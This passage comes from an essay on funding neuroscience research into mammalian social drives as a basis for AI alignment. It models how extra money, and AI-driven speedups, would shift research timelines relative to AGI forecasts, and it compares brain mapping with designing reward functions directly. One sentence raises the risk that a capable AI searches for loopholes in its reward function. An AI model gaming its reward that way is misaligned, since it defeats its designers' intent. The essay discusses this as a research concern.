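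The Human Genome Project is the usual example of a large mapping project that finished on time. It began in 1990 with a fifteen-year plan and was complete by 2003. In the IFP proposal, Marblestone and Payne credit its success to clear milestones and industrial equipment, and competition with Celera probably helped too. The benefits took longer. When scientists presented the draft genome in 2000, Celera's founder Craig Venter spoke of the potential to reduce cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes". The large public study of ovarian cancer that Kao opens with came out in 2011, and in 2023 she still described cancer as the second leading cause of death in the United States.

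### What the field receives now and what more it could use

The US government's main source of money for brain mapping is shrinking. The NIH part of the BRAIN Initiative received $680 million in fiscal 2023, $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 promised some of this money in advance, but only up to fiscal 2026. Marblestone and Payne point out that the law gave nothing to the National Science Foundation, which they want to host their project. Unless Congress extends the law's funding, the programme will depend entirely on annual budgets from fiscal 2027. New public money might therefore only replace what has been lost, in which case k would be close to 1.

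Private funding could also speed up research on the cortex. The largest donor, Astera, mostly supports work related to the cortex. If the budget for cortex research also doubled, with an e of 0.5, that research would finish after 10.6 years instead of 15. The doubled programme on drives would then finish 10.6 years after the cortex research, instead of 6.2 years after it.

How much a fixed sum can achieve depends on how much the field receives now, which nobody has counted. The table uses three invented figures for current spending on social drives research and adds the IFP proposal's $30 million a year, assuming all of it goes to that research. T is still 30 years, and the two numbers in the last columns are for e = 0.2 and e = 0.5.

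| Present spending a year | New budget | Years saved if the extra money continues | Years saved if it stops after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | 3 times | 5.9 or 12.7 | 1.2 or 3.7 |
| $60 million | 1.5 times | 2.3 or 5.5 | 0.4 or 1.1 |
| $300 million | 1.1 times | 0.6 or 1.4 | 0.1 or 0.2 |

If research on drives is neglected, that partly explains the gap and also determines how much a donor can do about it. A five-year programme saves little time unless the field is tiny or the programme produces a tool that speeds up later work.

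Experimental laboratories could probably use more money quickly. The NIH used to fund 60 per cent of applications and now funds 10 per cent, according to *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?*, Statecraft's interview with Mike Lauer, who oversaw the agency's grants to outside researchers until 2025. Some of the rejected applications must be good proposals to study drives. The shortage of theorists is a tighter limit. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that few researchers have tried to connect this view of the brain to AI alignment, and he names only Byrnes and Beren Millidge.

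Building a map is the easiest way to spend a large sum quickly, since an organisation can order microscopes and hire engineers. Extra funding would therefore go most easily to the part of the work that is already moving fastest. Marblestone and Payne argue that university laboratories can't spend money this way because their staff need publications for tenure and their grants run on short cycles, which is a fair argument for a separate organisation.

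### How AI changes the speed of each part

AI and automation have made brain mapping much faster. Jain and Lichtman estimate a speedup of about forty times for worm connectomes, but they call interpreting the maps an "even more formidable challenge" than making them.

Faster mapping shortens only the mapping part of the work. Suppose that of the 30 years, mapping accounts for 10 and experiments and interpretation for 20. If AI makes mapping ten times as fast, the total falls to 21 years. Making mapping a hundred times as fast would save less than one further year. To get below 20, AI would have to speed up the experiments and interpretation too.

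Jain and Lichtman think extra funding could change which comes first. They propose training AI on recordings from some of the neurons in a piece of tissue, together with a full map of its wiring, so that it learns to estimate what the map leaves out, such as the strength of each synapse. But someone still has to record from a living animal, and AI can't shorten the time some experiments take, such as waiting for a mouse to become lonely.

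Work on the cortex may gain more from AI because more of it can be done on a computer. A programmer or an AI system can test a proposed learning rule in an artificial network within hours. If AI made research on the cortex three times as fast, it would take 5 years instead of 15. Research on the drives would take 21 years, so the gap would be 16 years, slightly wider than if AI helped neither. This uneven speedup seems a more serious threat to the fifth premise than a low e, since a donor can't do much to stop it.

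### A five-year project and the forecasts for AGI

Suppose Congress funded the IFP plan at once and the project started in January 2027. The table sets its timetable beside recent forecasts.

| Forecast | Date | State of the project |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A pilot map, with the first mouse brain under way |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site, for the "first general AI system" | October 2032 | All five maps finished for less than a year |
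| Median superforecaster, for AGI | 2047 | About fifteen years of follow-up research |
| Median expert, for AGI | 2050 | About eighteen years |

OpenAI gave its target in *Research acceleration*, and the Metaculus date comes from the site's list of questions in July 2026. The last two dates are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Both assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the institute's demanding definition requires the AI to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of prediction. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

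None of these forecasts is specifically about brain-like AGI, which Byrnes guessed was 5 to 25 years away. An automated researcher built from language models could still make it arrive sooner by working on brain-like algorithms.

If AGI comes by 2032, the project can't produce results in time. Marblestone himself writes in Asterisk that testing Byrnes's theory would take mapping megaprojects and new research groups, and would probably need "more than a few years to bear fruit". The first mouse map is due at the end of 2028. If a laboratory then needs five to seven years to explain one drive, the first explanation would arrive between 2033 and 2035.

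In the model, counting from 2027, neuroscientists understand the drives in 2057 without extra money. Doubling the budget moves that date to 2048 if e is 0.5, or to 2053 if e is 0.2. The extra money therefore makes the research ready in time only if dangerous AGI arrives between the earlier date and 2057. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2030 to 2060, the chance of that is about 29 per cent with an e of 0.5, and 13 per cent with an e of 0.2. For a five-year programme that raises annual funding from $60 million to $90 million, the chance is roughly 1 to 4 per cent.

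Even a few per cent chance of changing which comes first could be a good use of $150 million, since the harm might be human extinction. The chance would be higher if the map sped up later work, or if few circuits were involved and working out the drives took 15 years instead of 30. It would be lower if AGI were likely to arrive in the next decade, as many people at AI companies expect. The figure also leaves out the benefit of finishing the research sooner even if AGI still comes first.

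### Two other uses for the money

A donor could pay people to design reward functions without waiting for neuroscience. If each researcher cost $400,000 a year, including computing, $30 million a year would employ 75. They could start in 2027 and test ideas on simulated creatures within weeks. For example, they could build one creature with the mechanism that Byrnes thinks keeps sympathy from wearing off and one without it, then compare how long their sympathy lasts.

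Marblestone's own account of AI research gives some support to direct design. He writes in Asterisk that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules, while the signals that train a system remain "deeply underexplored". If so, designing those signals directly should also lead to easy early discoveries, probably sooner than animal experiments can.

Marblestone and Payne would reply that people who design motives without a map of the brain have little to guide them. Their objection has some force, because simulated creatures are weak, and a reward function that makes them kind may fail in a system clever enough to look for loopholes. Evolution has at least tested the motives of mammals in real animals over a very long time, although never in one as powerful as an AGI.

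The donor could instead pay researchers to infer drives from human behaviour. They would be studying the right species, and a great deal of data already exists. But as with the berry-eating creature, many reward functions fit the same choices when little is at stake. Researchers can raise the stakes somewhat, but they can't ethically offer a volunteer anything like the choices an AGI would face. Behavioural studies would be more useful for checking whether a rule found in mice also holds in people, which is necessary before anyone relies on that rule.

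How a donor should divide the money depends largely on when they expect AGI. Someone who expects it before about 2035 should put nearly everything into direct design, because research on animals can't produce a tested rule by then. Someone who expects it in the 2040s or later has reason to pay for laboratories and maps as well. Direct design makes sense as a first step either way, because simulations could show which details of a circuit change a creature's behaviour and are therefore worth studying for years in mice.
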